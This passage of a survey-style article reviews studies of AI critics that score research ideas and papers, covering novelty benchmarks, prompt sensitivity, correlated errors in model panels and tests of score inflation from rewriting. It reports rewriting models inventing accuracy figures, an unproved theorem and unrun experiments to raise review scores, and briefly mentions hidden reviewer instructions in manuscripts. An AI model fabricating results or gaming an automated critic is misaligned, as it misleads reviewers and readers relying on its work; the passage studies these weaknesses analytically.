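The last three rows of the table come from critics that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings, starting from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The critic reads an idea and produces three numbers, called rewards, for novelty, feasibility and probability. Training uses pairs of ideas rated by the same scientist. For each dimension *d*, the loss is:

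*L*<sub>d</sub> = −log *σ*( *s*<sub>d</sub> · [*r*<sub>d</sub>(*a*) − *r*<sub>d</sub>(*b*)] − *λ* · *m*<sub>d</sub> )

Here *r*<sub>d</sub>(*a*) and *r*<sub>d</sub>(*b*) are the rewards for the two ideas, and *s*<sub>d</sub> is +1 if the scientist rated *a* higher and −1 if they rated *b* higher. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The total loss is a weighted sum over the three dimensions.

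Without its last term, this is the loss for the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to learn from comparisons. That model treats *σ* of the difference in reward as the probability that one idea beats the other, and training raises the probability of the scientist's choice. The last term adds a margin equal to the gap between the scientist's two ratings, *m*<sub>d</sub>, times a constant, *λ*, so the critic has to separate the rewards of ideas rated 8 and 2 more widely than those of ideas rated 6 and 5.

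Suppose *λ* is 1 and the critic gives the preferred idea a reward 1 higher than the other's. If the scientist's ratings also differed by 1, the loss is −log *σ*(0), or 0.69. If they differed by 5, the loss is −log *σ*(−4), or 4.02, and training pushes the rewards much further apart. In a search over settings, the best *λ* was 1 for biology and social science, 0.1 for chemistry and 0 for medicine, where the margin did not help.

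The critic's accuracy also depended on which pairs it was trained on. A scientist's ranking of five ideas gives ten pairs, but six of them follow from the four pairs of neighbouring ideas. When Bao and colleagues included these redundant pairs, the critic reached about 90% accuracy on its training data but less than 60% on new data, so they kept only the neighbouring pairs. Specialised critics also needed plenty of data from their field. The chemistry critic was right about feasibility on only 48% of pairs.

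Bao and colleagues compare these results with a 61.0% agreement rate between human reviewers, which the biology critic exceeds on all three dimensions. But the human figure comes from a different dataset, 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. The team took pairs of papers from the same conference and counted how often two sets of reviewers gave the higher score to the same paper. Each paper had its own reviewers, so some disagreements arose only because some reviewers were harsher than others. In the Chicago pairs, a single scientist had rated both ideas, so the critic's task was easier in that respect. The comparison therefore does not show that the critic judges ideas better than a second scientist would.

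The critic's prompt also included the scientist's own hypotheses, which a research system would usually lack. Scientists tended to rate ideas resembling their own as more feasible and probable, but less novel. A critic could therefore beat chance by measuring that resemblance, without judging the idea on its merits. Comparing the critic with a rule based on resemblance alone would show how much of its accuracy comes from this.

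### Grading novelty

Developers of idea generators advertise novelty more often than any other quality, and conference reviews provide a larger supply of judgements about it. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) used these reviews to build RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers scored novelty separately. They dropped papers whose novelty scores differed by more than one point, averaged the remaining scores for each paper and converted the averages to grades from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). A model rewrote each paper as a short idea without results. The critic reads this idea with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, then grades its novelty and explains the grade.

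GPT-5, the best of seven models, had a macro F1 of 17.2 out of 100, averaged over the five grades. Picking grades at random, in proportion to how common they are, would score about 20. The models' grades clustered at 3 and 4, and none correctly identified any idea with a grade of 1. GPT-5 was off by 0.93 grades on average, while always answering 3 would give an average error of 0.86.

The models' written reasons looked much better than their grades. According to GPT-4.1, which marked them, the reasons covered most of the reviewers' points and contained very little that was invented. The measure is generous, though, because it counts every matching point in the model's text, so a model can improve its result by repeating a point.

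Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, retested the benchmark on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and none scored above 17.1. They suspected that the models form a better judgement than they express, and then retreat to a safe middle grade. Their remedy has three steps:

1. The model reasons about the idea using verbal descriptions of the grades, without numbers.
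2. When the reasoning ends, a simple classifier reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that the model has computed internally at that point, and predicts the grade. Schopf and colleagues train this classifier on the benchmark's 1,104 training ideas and leave the language model unchanged.
3. The system inserts the description of the predicted grade into the text, and the model continues from there to write its reasons.

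Across nine open models, this method beat the best alternative by an average of 22.3% (relative), and the critics used the whole scale more often. The best macro F1 was still low at 25.2, and the weakest model scored 20.0, no better than proportional guessing. Developers also cannot use the method on models whose hidden states are private.

It is also unclear how much the reasoning contributes. With the open model GPT-OSS-20B, reading the hidden state at the first word-fragment of the reasoning gave 22.65, and at the last, 22.78. With Llama-3.1-70B, the earlier reading was slightly better. These differences are small for a test of 277 ideas, only 15 of which have the lowest grade.

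### When experts and models prefer different questions

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, simplified the task by testing research questions, which do not yet specify a method. They reconstructed the questions behind 746 computer-science papers, then had language models read the earlier work and propose five questions of their own. In 50 cases, two experts and two models judged whether the paper's question or the best of GPT-5.5's five was less obvious.

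| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Second expert | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other in 60% of cases and the models agreed with each other in 52%, but agreement between an expert and a model ranged from 22% to 40%. Much of this gap arises because the experts and the models had opposite overall preferences. Given how often the first expert and Gemini chose each side, they would have agreed in about 19% of cases by chance, close to the actual 22%. The two experts would have agreed in about 50% of cases by chance, so their 60% reflects only modest agreement about individual questions.

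The experts found many generated questions narrow and too closely tied to the papers that the model had read. The models could detect some of this when asked about it specifically, but not when asked only to judge novelty. On a scale from 0 to 3 for dependence on a single source, Gemini gave the authors' questions an average of 0.47 and the generated ones averages of 1.00 to 1.55, depending on the generator. Comparing questions side by side made the models' judgements worse. Both models scored a GPT-5.5 question as less obvious than the authors' in 49% of cases, up from 27% when they scored the questions separately.

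### Verdicts that change with the wording

A critic's verdict on novelty can also depend on how the developer phrases the request. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on ideas that should have been easy to tell apart. The novel ones came from highly rated ICLR 2026 papers that most reviewers had praised for originality and none had faulted for lacking it. The less novel ones came from rejected papers with the opposite pattern of reviews, or from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when prompted with only the name of a research area.

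One prompt stated that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked the critic which was which. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. On pairs that included a generated idea, switching prompts changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and its verdict on 55.8% of pairs, even though each verdict combined six answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was less sensitive to the prompt than GPT-5.4 on these pairs but more sensitive on pairs of human ideas. A developer who tested both models on human ideas could therefore choose the one that is less stable when judging generated ideas.

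Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that every generated idea was less novel than its human counterpart. An expert judged 30 of the pairs and agreed every time, including on 25 that the study's strongest critic had got wrong, but nobody checked the rest. Errors in these labels could change a critic's measured accuracy, but they could not explain the instability, because when two prompts produce opposite verdicts on the same pair, at least one is wrong whatever the label.

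The usual remedies helped little. Reducing the models' reasoning effort lowered scores by at most seven points, and some models did better with less. Supplying related papers improved some critics but misled others. One critic correctly judged a combination of two concepts novel, then reversed its judgement after reading separate papers on each concept. A newer model with unlimited web search cost ten times as much as Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 11 points lower, although Opus had received only five abstracts of related papers. Two purpose-built novelty checkers, including the AI Scientist's, did worse than the cheapest prompted critic.

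Claude Opus 4.6 had a macro F1 of 88.9 when Sternlicht and colleagues had it judge human and generated ideas one at a time, far above any result on RINoBench. This is partly because their task was a yes-or-no judgement on ideas from the extremes, while RINoBench uses five grades. The novel papers in their data also had much higher overall ratings than the rejected ones, so a critic could do well by recognising strong papers in general.

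This instability affects published comparisons between generators. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model, changing the prompt alone moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 points. The same risk applies to benchmarks that depend on model judges. *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), for example, ranked more than 40 models partly by how a panel of other models scored their ideas for originality and feasibility.

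### Carrying the ideas out

Human ratings also need checking, and the best test so far is the 2024 study of proposals on prompting. In it, 49 researchers each wrote an idea, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated others on the same topics. A model rewrote all the ideas in one style so that reviewers could not recognise the source. Reviewers rated the agent's ideas as more novel than the researchers', 5.64 against 4.84 out of 10, but their ratings of overall quality did not differ significantly. The researchers may not have offered their best work, since 37 of the 49 came up with their idea on the spot.

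The agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked them by comparing pairs. Si and colleagues tested this critic on pairs of ICLR papers rewritten as proposals, and it picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time. On the new ideas, it agreed with the human reviewers about which were good and which were bad only 53.3% of the time, and the AI Scientist's reviewer agreed 43.3% of the time. The two tests differ, and the second used only half of a set of fewer than 150 ideas, but the results show that doing well on published papers does not guarantee doing well on untested ideas.

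A year later, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas, 19 written by people and 24 by the model. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. They could adjust the experiments but not the core method. New reviewers then scored the papers and code without knowing whether each idea came from a person or the model.

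| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure. Their final scores were also lower, but none of these differences is statistically significant when reviewers' scores are averaged for each idea. This supports the conclusion that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas, but it does not establish that the human ideas were better.

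Chance probably accounts for part of the fall. The 24 model ideas started with an average effectiveness rating of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the model's ideas in the earlier study. Unusually high first ratings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, but that alone would hardly bring the average down to 4.13.

The written reviews suggest why the scores changed. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. For example, one reviewer was impressed that a model-generated idea included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher running the project replaced the speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. In total, six model-generated ideas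 and no human ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way. Excluding those six did not change the main result.

The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since running an experiment does not change what earlier papers contain. The human ideas kept their novelty scores, so the new reviewers were not stricter about novelty in general. They may have recognised familiar methods more easily in a full paper, or marked down the novelty of ideas that had disappointed them in other ways.

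### Expert ratings as a reference

On most measures, an idea's score before execution correlated only weakly with its score afterwards, and for excitement about the model's ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Noise in both rounds of review would make any true relationship look weaker, and the 43 projects were all on prompting, so they don't establish how well experts predict results in other fields. The finding still matters for critics, because a critic trained to match experts' ratings of untested ideas learns to predict what experts expect, which may differ from how the ideas turn out.

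Suppose expert ratings correlate with eventual results at 0.3, and a critic's scores correlate with those ratings at 0.35. If the scores contain no information about results beyond what is in the ratings, they correlate with results at only 0.3 × 0.35, or about 0.11. The Chicago critics have the same limitation. Their accuracy on "probability" measures agreement with scientists' beliefs about which hypotheses are true, and nobody in the study tested the hypotheses.

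Expert ratings are more direct evidence of what scientists would choose to work on, but those choices are biased too. In the Chicago study, scientists' willingness to adopt an idea depended more than twice as much on how likely it was to be true as on its novelty or feasibility. They also favoured ideas that resembled their own, even after accounting for all three factors. A generator that optimised for their approval would move towards safe and familiar hypotheses.

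Some developers avoid this problem by training critics on measured experimental outcomes, but outcomes take much longer to collect than opinions. The Chicago scientists spent about 15 minutes rating five ideas, while the researchers recruited by Si and colleagues needed more than 4,000 hours to carry out 43 ideas.

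## Whether several critics are better than one

Collecting experimental outcomes is too slow and expensive for most ideas, so developers more often try to improve on a single review by combining several. The Automated Reviewer combines five reviews by the same model. Other systems use a panel of different models, in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. How much either approach helps depends on why the critics are wrong.

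### Random error and shared error

Part of a critic's error is random. Language models generate text partly by chance, so the same model can score the same paper differently on two runs. Averaging several runs removes most of this variation, but it does not remove errors that repeat on every run, such as a tendency to overrate papers that report many experiments. If different models share such an error, averaging across them does not remove it either.

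Suppose that *n* critics are equally accurate, that each one's error has variance *σ*², and that any two errors correlate at *ρ*. The error of their average score then has variance *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*. If the errors were independent, it would be *σ*² / *n*. Comparing the two gives the effective number of independent opinions:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Eight critics whose errors have a correlation *ρ* of 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.6 independent critics (8 / 3.1). Adding more critics cannot raise this effective number above 1 / *ρ*, or about 3.3.

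| Critics | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.1 | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| No limit | no limit | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The *ρ* in this formula is the correlation between the critics' errors. Their scores can also be correlated because the critics are accurate, since two perfect critics would always give the same score. Measuring *ρ* therefore requires a reference for identifying their errors.

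*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examined the labels that nine language models gave to 1,000 items with known answers. From the average correlation between the models' errors, 0.39, it estimated that the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Using better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across different providers and architectures.

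### Repeated runs of one model

Repeating a review helps, but the gains shrink quickly. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, the small model GPT-4o-mini rated 230 papers five times each from their abstracts. A single run correlated with the human reference at 0.396. Averaging two runs raised this to 0.460, and averaging five raised it to 0.482. This model was also unusually noisy. In a larger test, differences between papers accounted for only about 42% of the variation in its ratings.

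Averaging five runs did not correct the model's leniency. When a rating of 6 or more counted as an acceptance, the model's agreement with the conference's decisions was barely above chance with either one run or five (a kappa of about 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Moving the threshold so that the model rejected the right share of papers raised kappa to 0.29 with one run.

The largest test of repeatability is *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (2026), from the University of Auckland. Yang, Li and colleagues had language models each review 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions, which produced nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss reports in *56.5% Score Drift* (2026) that GPT-6 Sol, the steadiest model, gave the same score all ten times on 56.5% of papers. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the figure was in the low thirties. All ten scores were within one point of each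 other on 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

Voss treats these results as a failure of basic reliability, but ten identical scores in a row is a strict standard. A model that gave its usual score on 94.5% of runs would meet it for only 57% of papers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) found similar consistency on submissions to ICLR 2027. When four models each reviewed about two dozen papers a second time, between one and five papers crossed the threshold between accept and reject. With models like these, random variation matters mainly for papers near that threshold, and two or three runs should remove most of it.

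### A panel of eight models

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, December 2026) is the most thorough test of a mixed panel. It used 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. The conferences had recorded human judgements at four stages: the independent reviews, the authors' rebuttal, the reviewers' discussion and the area chair's decision. The panel had up to eight models, from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families.

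Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did, and Kimi K3 did best. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as human errors. If each model is as accurate as one person and human errors are independent, this result means that the models' errors correlate at between 0.24 and 0.33. The range is approximate because human errors are also somewhat correlated.

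A conference paper usually has three or four reviewers, so the panel's scores were nearly as good as those of a small human committee. However, the extra models added disappointingly little.

The panel's written reviews had shared gaps as well. Wei and colleagues pooled all eight, and the combined reviews still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. In the study by 45 scientists, a single model covered 27% of a given reviewer's points. If eight models each covered 27% independently, together they would miss only about 8%. Shared blind spots may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies used different papers and matching methods, and some points are so particular to one reviewer that eight more people would miss them too. The earlier study also found that models repeated each other's criticisms far more often than people did.

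The measure of missed weaknesses also leaves out valid concerns that only the panel's models raised, as Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) points out in its account of the study. An automated system matched the criticisms, and people checked a sample of its matches against their own annotations.

After the models read each other's reviews, their scores moved closer together but agreed no better with human scores. The models' scores also moved together in response to the authors' rebuttals, and the errors the models shared persisted to the final decision.

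When nine models acted as area chairs, all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers if they worked from AI reviews, and on 5.8% if they worked from the human reviews. Newsroom America describes one paper, rejected by the conference, that all nine models accepted based on the AI reviews but most rejected based on the human ones. The comparison favours the human reviews because the conferences had based their decisions on them. Still, a developer who assumes that a unanimous verdict is correct would be wrong fairly often, judged by the conferences' decisions.

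Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more diverse models, pointing out weaknesses that the panel had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. Independence alone would be of little use, because a developer can always make critics' errors less correlated by adding random noise to their scores, which makes each critic worse. The panel improves only if its members have different information or notice different things.

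### Similar scores and similar reviews

Baumann and colleagues found the same problem, which they call a "hivemind" effect, in reviews of ICLR 2026 papers. They had agents based on GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 papers. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores.

These two figures give a rough estimate of how much error the critics share. As calculated earlier, a correlation of 0.15 with one noisy reviewer corresponds to about 0.40 with the reviewers' consensus. If two critics had only that consensus in common, their scores would correlate at 0.40 × 0.40, or 0.16. Their scores actually correlate at 0.49, so they have a good deal more in common. If everything apart from the consensus counts as error, their errors correlate at (0.49 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 0.39.

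Eight such critics would be equivalent to 2.1 independent ones. Their average score would correlate with the consensus at about 0.54, compared with 0.78 if their errors were independent. With so few papers, these estimates could all be quite inaccurate, but they are consistent with the results from the panel of eight.

Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews were with a model that converts each review into a list of numbers, so that reviews with similar meaning and wording get similar lists. Human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811 out of a maximum of 1, and AI reviews 0.882. For reviews of different papers, the averages were 0.470 for humans, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1, so the AI reviews were evidently less specific to the paper. Claude's reviews used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of papers, while no comparable phrase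 appeared in even 1% of the human reviews.

The measure also picks up shared style, so it overstates how often the critics made the same points. But comparing only weaknesses and questions made the difference between AI and human reviews of the same paper clearer, so generic summaries cannot explain it. The gap was much smaller among reviews actually submitted to ICLR 2026. Reviews that a detector labelled AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486 across papers, compared with 0.467 for the rest.

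On 8,015 papers with at least one submitted review of each kind, the average human score predicted the conference's decisions with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for the average AI score. The people who submitted the AI-generated reviews may have chosen the scores themselves, so this comparison does not directly measure how good a language model is as a critic. Only 21% of all reviews were AI-generated, so the human averages probably included more reviews and were less noisy. Even so, these results give no sign that greater agreement among AI reviews made their scores more useful.

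### Whether consistency is a virtue

A defender of these critics could reply that a reviewing system should aim for agreement among them. Human reviewers disagree so much that whether many papers are accepted depends on luck, and a critic that applies one standard to every paper reduces the role of luck. Models might also agree because they detect real strengths and faults that people overlook. Comparisons with peer review would count those cases as errors because they use human judgement as the reference.

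The reply is right that random variation between runs makes it harder to rank candidates fairly. But a critic can be consistent without being able to tell good papers from bad. In Guo's test, 20 models rated papers on a four-point scale and gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2 to 23 of 24 papers. On a separate set of 40 ICLR 2026 papers, its ratings had an AUC of 0.49, no better than guessing. When asked where each paper would rank among all submissions, it reached 0.66, so it could distinguish between papers to some extent, but its near-constant ratings concealed this.

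A critic can also apply the wrong standard consistently, and repeating its reviews would not reveal this. When Guo reran Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, each changed its verdict on just one paper. Yet on 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions, Opus 4.6 would have accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 only 10%.

The idea that models detect what people miss is more plausible for specific faults than for overall scores, and a person can check a fault against the paper. All four of Guo's main models identified the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section of a prize-winning paper, and then rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2. The discrepancy was easy to verify, but nothing in the paper could settle how much it should affect the rating.

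### When a panel is worth its cost

Panels are most useful for finding possible faults, because a fault that only one critic notices is kept when the reviews are pooled. Models from different families tend to raise different objections. In Guo's test, Gemini 4 models reported mathematical or technical errors in 33% to 62% of reviews, compared with 8% to 29% for GPT models. GPT models objected that the claims went beyond the evidence in 50% to 79% of reviews, compared with 17% to 33% for Gemini models.

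A panel of critics also collects every member's false alarms. If the best and worst of Hamroun's four models missed planted flaws independently, together they would catch about 67% of them, compared with 60.5% for the best alone. But one of the four recommended major revision or rejection for every article, so a panel that let any single member hold back a paper would never pass one. Someone therefore has to check the pooled objections.

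For scoring, two or three good critics from different model families provide most of the benefit of a larger panel. At an error correlation of 0.3, three critics are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and five more add only 0.7. This calculation assumes the critics are equally accurate, so adding a weak one can make the average worse. The critics' scores also need a common scale, or the result will depend on which models are on the panel. Guo cites a five-model panel that ranked rejected papers in line with the conference's ratings, although its absolute grades changed when its members did.

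A developer can also check how often the critics disagree before paying for more of them. In their study of planted errors, Zubeldia and colleagues used three model judges for two tasks. In the first, the judges had a description of the planted error and decided whether a review mentioned it. Their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, so a second judge added little. In the second, the judges had no answer key and decided whether an objection to an unaltered paper was valid. Their verdicts correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, so several judges are worth paying for, though their majority verdict can still be wrong.

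Adding a human reviewer to a panel of models can help more than adding further models. At an error correlation of 0.3, a ninth model raises the panel's effective number of independent critics from 2.58 to 2.65. An equally accurate person whose errors were independent of the models' would raise it to about 3.6 if weighted correctly in the average, which is more than any number of extra models could achieve. People and models probably share some errors, so the real gain would be smaller. Wei and colleagues recommend using AI reviews to surface concerns, and caution against letting a panel of models score papers with no person involved.

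## Testing whether the score rises when the research has not improved

A critic can score finished papers sensibly and still give a paper a higher score after edits that don't change the research. Developers can test for this by rewriting only a paper's presentation and checking whether its score changes.

The test needs a control, because a critic's scores vary from run to run. Suppose that half of the variation in its scores is random. A paper that first scores one point below average will then score about half a point higher on a second review, even if nobody has edited it. This is called regression to the mean, and a team that rewrites only its low-scoring papers could easily mistake it for the effect of rewriting. The remedy is to have the critic review the originals again as well:

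effect of rewriting = average score of the rewritten papers − average score of the unedited papers on a second review

### Paper laundering

Baumann and colleagues took 60 random submissions to ICLR 2026 and had a critic review each one. They then gave the paper's source text and the review to a language model, which rewrote the whole paper in one pass for about $0.25, and the critic reviewed the new version. They tested four rewriting prompts, two rewriting models and three critics, for a total of 24 conditions. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the gain was statistically significant in nearly every condition. The two GPT critics tended to raise their scores more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Both rewriting models were also GPT models, so the GPT critics may have given higher scores to text from their own model family.

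The study does not report a second review of the unedited papers, so we do not know how many individual papers would have scored higher without any rewriting. The lack of a second review matters little for the average gain, because the team had not chosen the papers for their low scores.

A bigger problem is that the rewrites changed the papers' content. The model was prompted to resolve every weakness and add missing content, although it could not run experiments. Baumann and colleagues read five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most changes were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions, but one paper had gained a section of invented accuracy figures and another a theorem without a proof. None of this improved the research. However, rewarding invented results is a different fault from rewarding wording, and the 0.45 points include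 the effects of both.

Rewriting also made the papers more alike. The average similarity between papers, measured on their abstracts and introductions, rose by 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. If authors all write for the same critic, papers could converge on whatever style it scores highly.

Baumann and colleagues point out that authors can launder a paper without breaking any current conference policy. But they warn that doing so risks plagiarism and scientific misconduct, because authors are responsible for everything in the paper, including text that a model wrote. Most conferences do forbid hiding instructions to the reviewer in a manuscript. Teo and colleagues found that this trick affects some reviewing systems more than others.

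### Whether clearer writing is a real improvement

A laundered paper may deserve its higher score if laundering made it clearer and therefore better. Baumann and colleagues agree that language models can improve readability, but reply that laundering involves no human oversight, is aimed at the critic's preferences, and makes papers more alike even when it makes them clearer. It is still unknown whether readers would find the laundered papers better, because nobody asked them.

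The best evidence for the objection comes from *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system from Meta that revises a paper's text to raise its score on a rubric designed to predict citations. The system cannot edit tables, and its prompt forbids changes to the results. For 364 papers, three people with machine-learning experience compared the original with the revision without knowing which was which. A majority preferred the revision for 287 papers (79%), and the revision won about 74% of the individual votes.

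Rewriting can therefore produce a paper that human readers also value. But the judges chose the version with higher overall quality, and a paper can win that comparison by explaining the same research better. The rubric scores also rose steeply for papers with deeper problems. In one set of runs, papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected gained 2.98 points, almost as much as the 3.33 points for borderline papers, though they still ended with lower scores.

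Greater clarity does not explain every gain either. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports that meaning-preserving rewording changed critics' judgements without any obvious change in fluency. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) describes a paper whose score rose to 6 out of 10 after changes to its presentation, with the same data and results. Three of the critic's six objections disappeared and the others became milder. One of the original objections was that the paper used only two datasets, which was still true after the changes, though a better explanation of that choice may help readers.

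### Ten rounds of editing, with a control

Hatzel and colleagues included the missing control in *Review Arcade*. They used 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review from 2024 and 2025, about a third of which were rejected. In each of ten rounds, the open model Qwen3.6-35B reviewed the paper and proposed one edit in response to its review. The same model then checked whether the edit was of a permitted type. If it was not, the paper stayed unchanged for that round. For the control, the model reviewed each unedited paper ten times.

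The team tried three editing regimes. The "constrained" regime allowed only cosmetic edits, such as clarifying or reorganising the text. The "default" regime listed the same permitted edits, but its prompt neither forbade nor encouraged deeper changes. The "adversarial" regime let the model invent experiments, results and citations. The table compares each paper's first and last scores. The effect size is the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

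| Regime | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27.1% | 44.7% | 28.2% | −0.03 |
| Default | 30.6% | 44.1% | 25.3% | 0.07 |
| Adversarial (fabrication allowed) | 35.6% | 35.9% | 28.5% | 0.10 |
| Constrained (cosmetic edits) | 36.0% | 41.7% | 22.4% | 0.20 |

Cosmetic editing raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% scored higher without any editing. The edits therefore account for about nine percentage points of the 36%. The share of papers whose scores fell was about six percentage points lower with the edits. The effect was larger for rejected papers, of which 42% scored higher and 19% scored lower with edits, compared with 26% and 29% without them.

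The default prompt's effect was not significant at the study's strict threshold of 0.001, but the p-value of 0.012 is still weak evidence of a small effect.

Permission to fabricate raised scores less than cosmetic editing did. The model almost always used it to describe experiments that nobody had run. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller because these additions contradicted other parts of the paper, or because safety training kept the model from inventing stronger evidence. More scores still rose than fell, so the smaller gain is not evidence that the critic can detect fabrication. The published percentages fit a sample of 660 papers, not 984, so this regime seems to have covered only part of the set.

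The critic, Qwen3.6-35B, predicted human scores poorly even before any editing. Its average error across prompts was 0.74 on the five-point scale, while guessing 2.5 for every paper gave an error of 0.68. The lowest error among all the models and prompts that Hatzel and colleagues tried was 0.65. With the review prompt used in the editing loop, the critic's score also varied across three runs for 79% of papers, which makes a small effect of editing hard to detect.

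### Why the two studies differ

Baumann and colleagues had strong GPT models rewrite whole papers and allowed the models to add content, while Hatzel and colleagues had a smaller model make at most ten limited edits. Baumann's critics could also score in tenths of a point out of ten. The critic in *Review Arcade* scored in half points out of five, so a slight improvement would often leave its score unchanged.

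The prompts may also be more alike than their labels suggest. Hatzel and colleagues write that they based their default prompt on Baumann's, but in their appendix it is the "constrained" prompt that repeats much of Baumann's wording, including the goal of a higher score from reviewers. If the appendix is right, the prompt closest to Baumann's produced the largest gain, and the two studies largely agree.

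Neither study had people review the edited papers. Hatzel and colleagues call this the best possible experiment but say it is virtually impossible to run. Repeating a conference's full review process would be difficult, but the blind comparison in *APRES* shows that a simpler version is practical.

### Papers written by language models

If critics reward a certain style, they may also favour papers that language models write. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference to test this. It took 100 human submissions to ICLR and had DeepSeek models write a matching set from the same keywords. The models predicted the experimental results in their papers, because running the experiments would have taken too long. A reviewing system, also built on a DeepSeek model, accepted each paper whose scores averaged at least 6.

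It accepted 78% of the model-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. The average scores were much closer, at 6.21 and 5.94, so many papers must have scored near the threshold, where a small bias can change many decisions.

People did not share the critic's preference. Li, Gu and colleagues asked annotators which paper was better in the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps. The annotators chose the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the model-written one in 33.3%. These percentages are consistent with 17 and 10 out of 30 judgements, too few to establish that people prefer the human-written papers.

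The papers in each pair described different research, so this comparison does not isolate style. A second experiment came closer to doing so by having a model polish the wording of human-written papers one paragraph at a time. Scores rose with the share of text polished, from 5.69 for the originals to 5.94 with 40% polished. The originals scored below the 5.94 average for all human-written papers, so regression to the mean may explain part of the gain.

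*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found little sign in real peer review that reviewers who use language models favour papers written with their help. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, using a detector to estimate how much of each text came from a language model. At ICLR, reviewers who used a model scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference between these gaps shrank to 0.10 when they compared reviews of the same paper, and was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

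Their explanation is that model-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and that model-assisted papers are more often weak. The papers contained some machine-written text, and people could adjust the scores, so the study does not rule out a stronger bias when a critic works alone on fully generated papers. Even general leniency would be a problem for a research system if most of its papers are weak.

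### Confident and cautious wording

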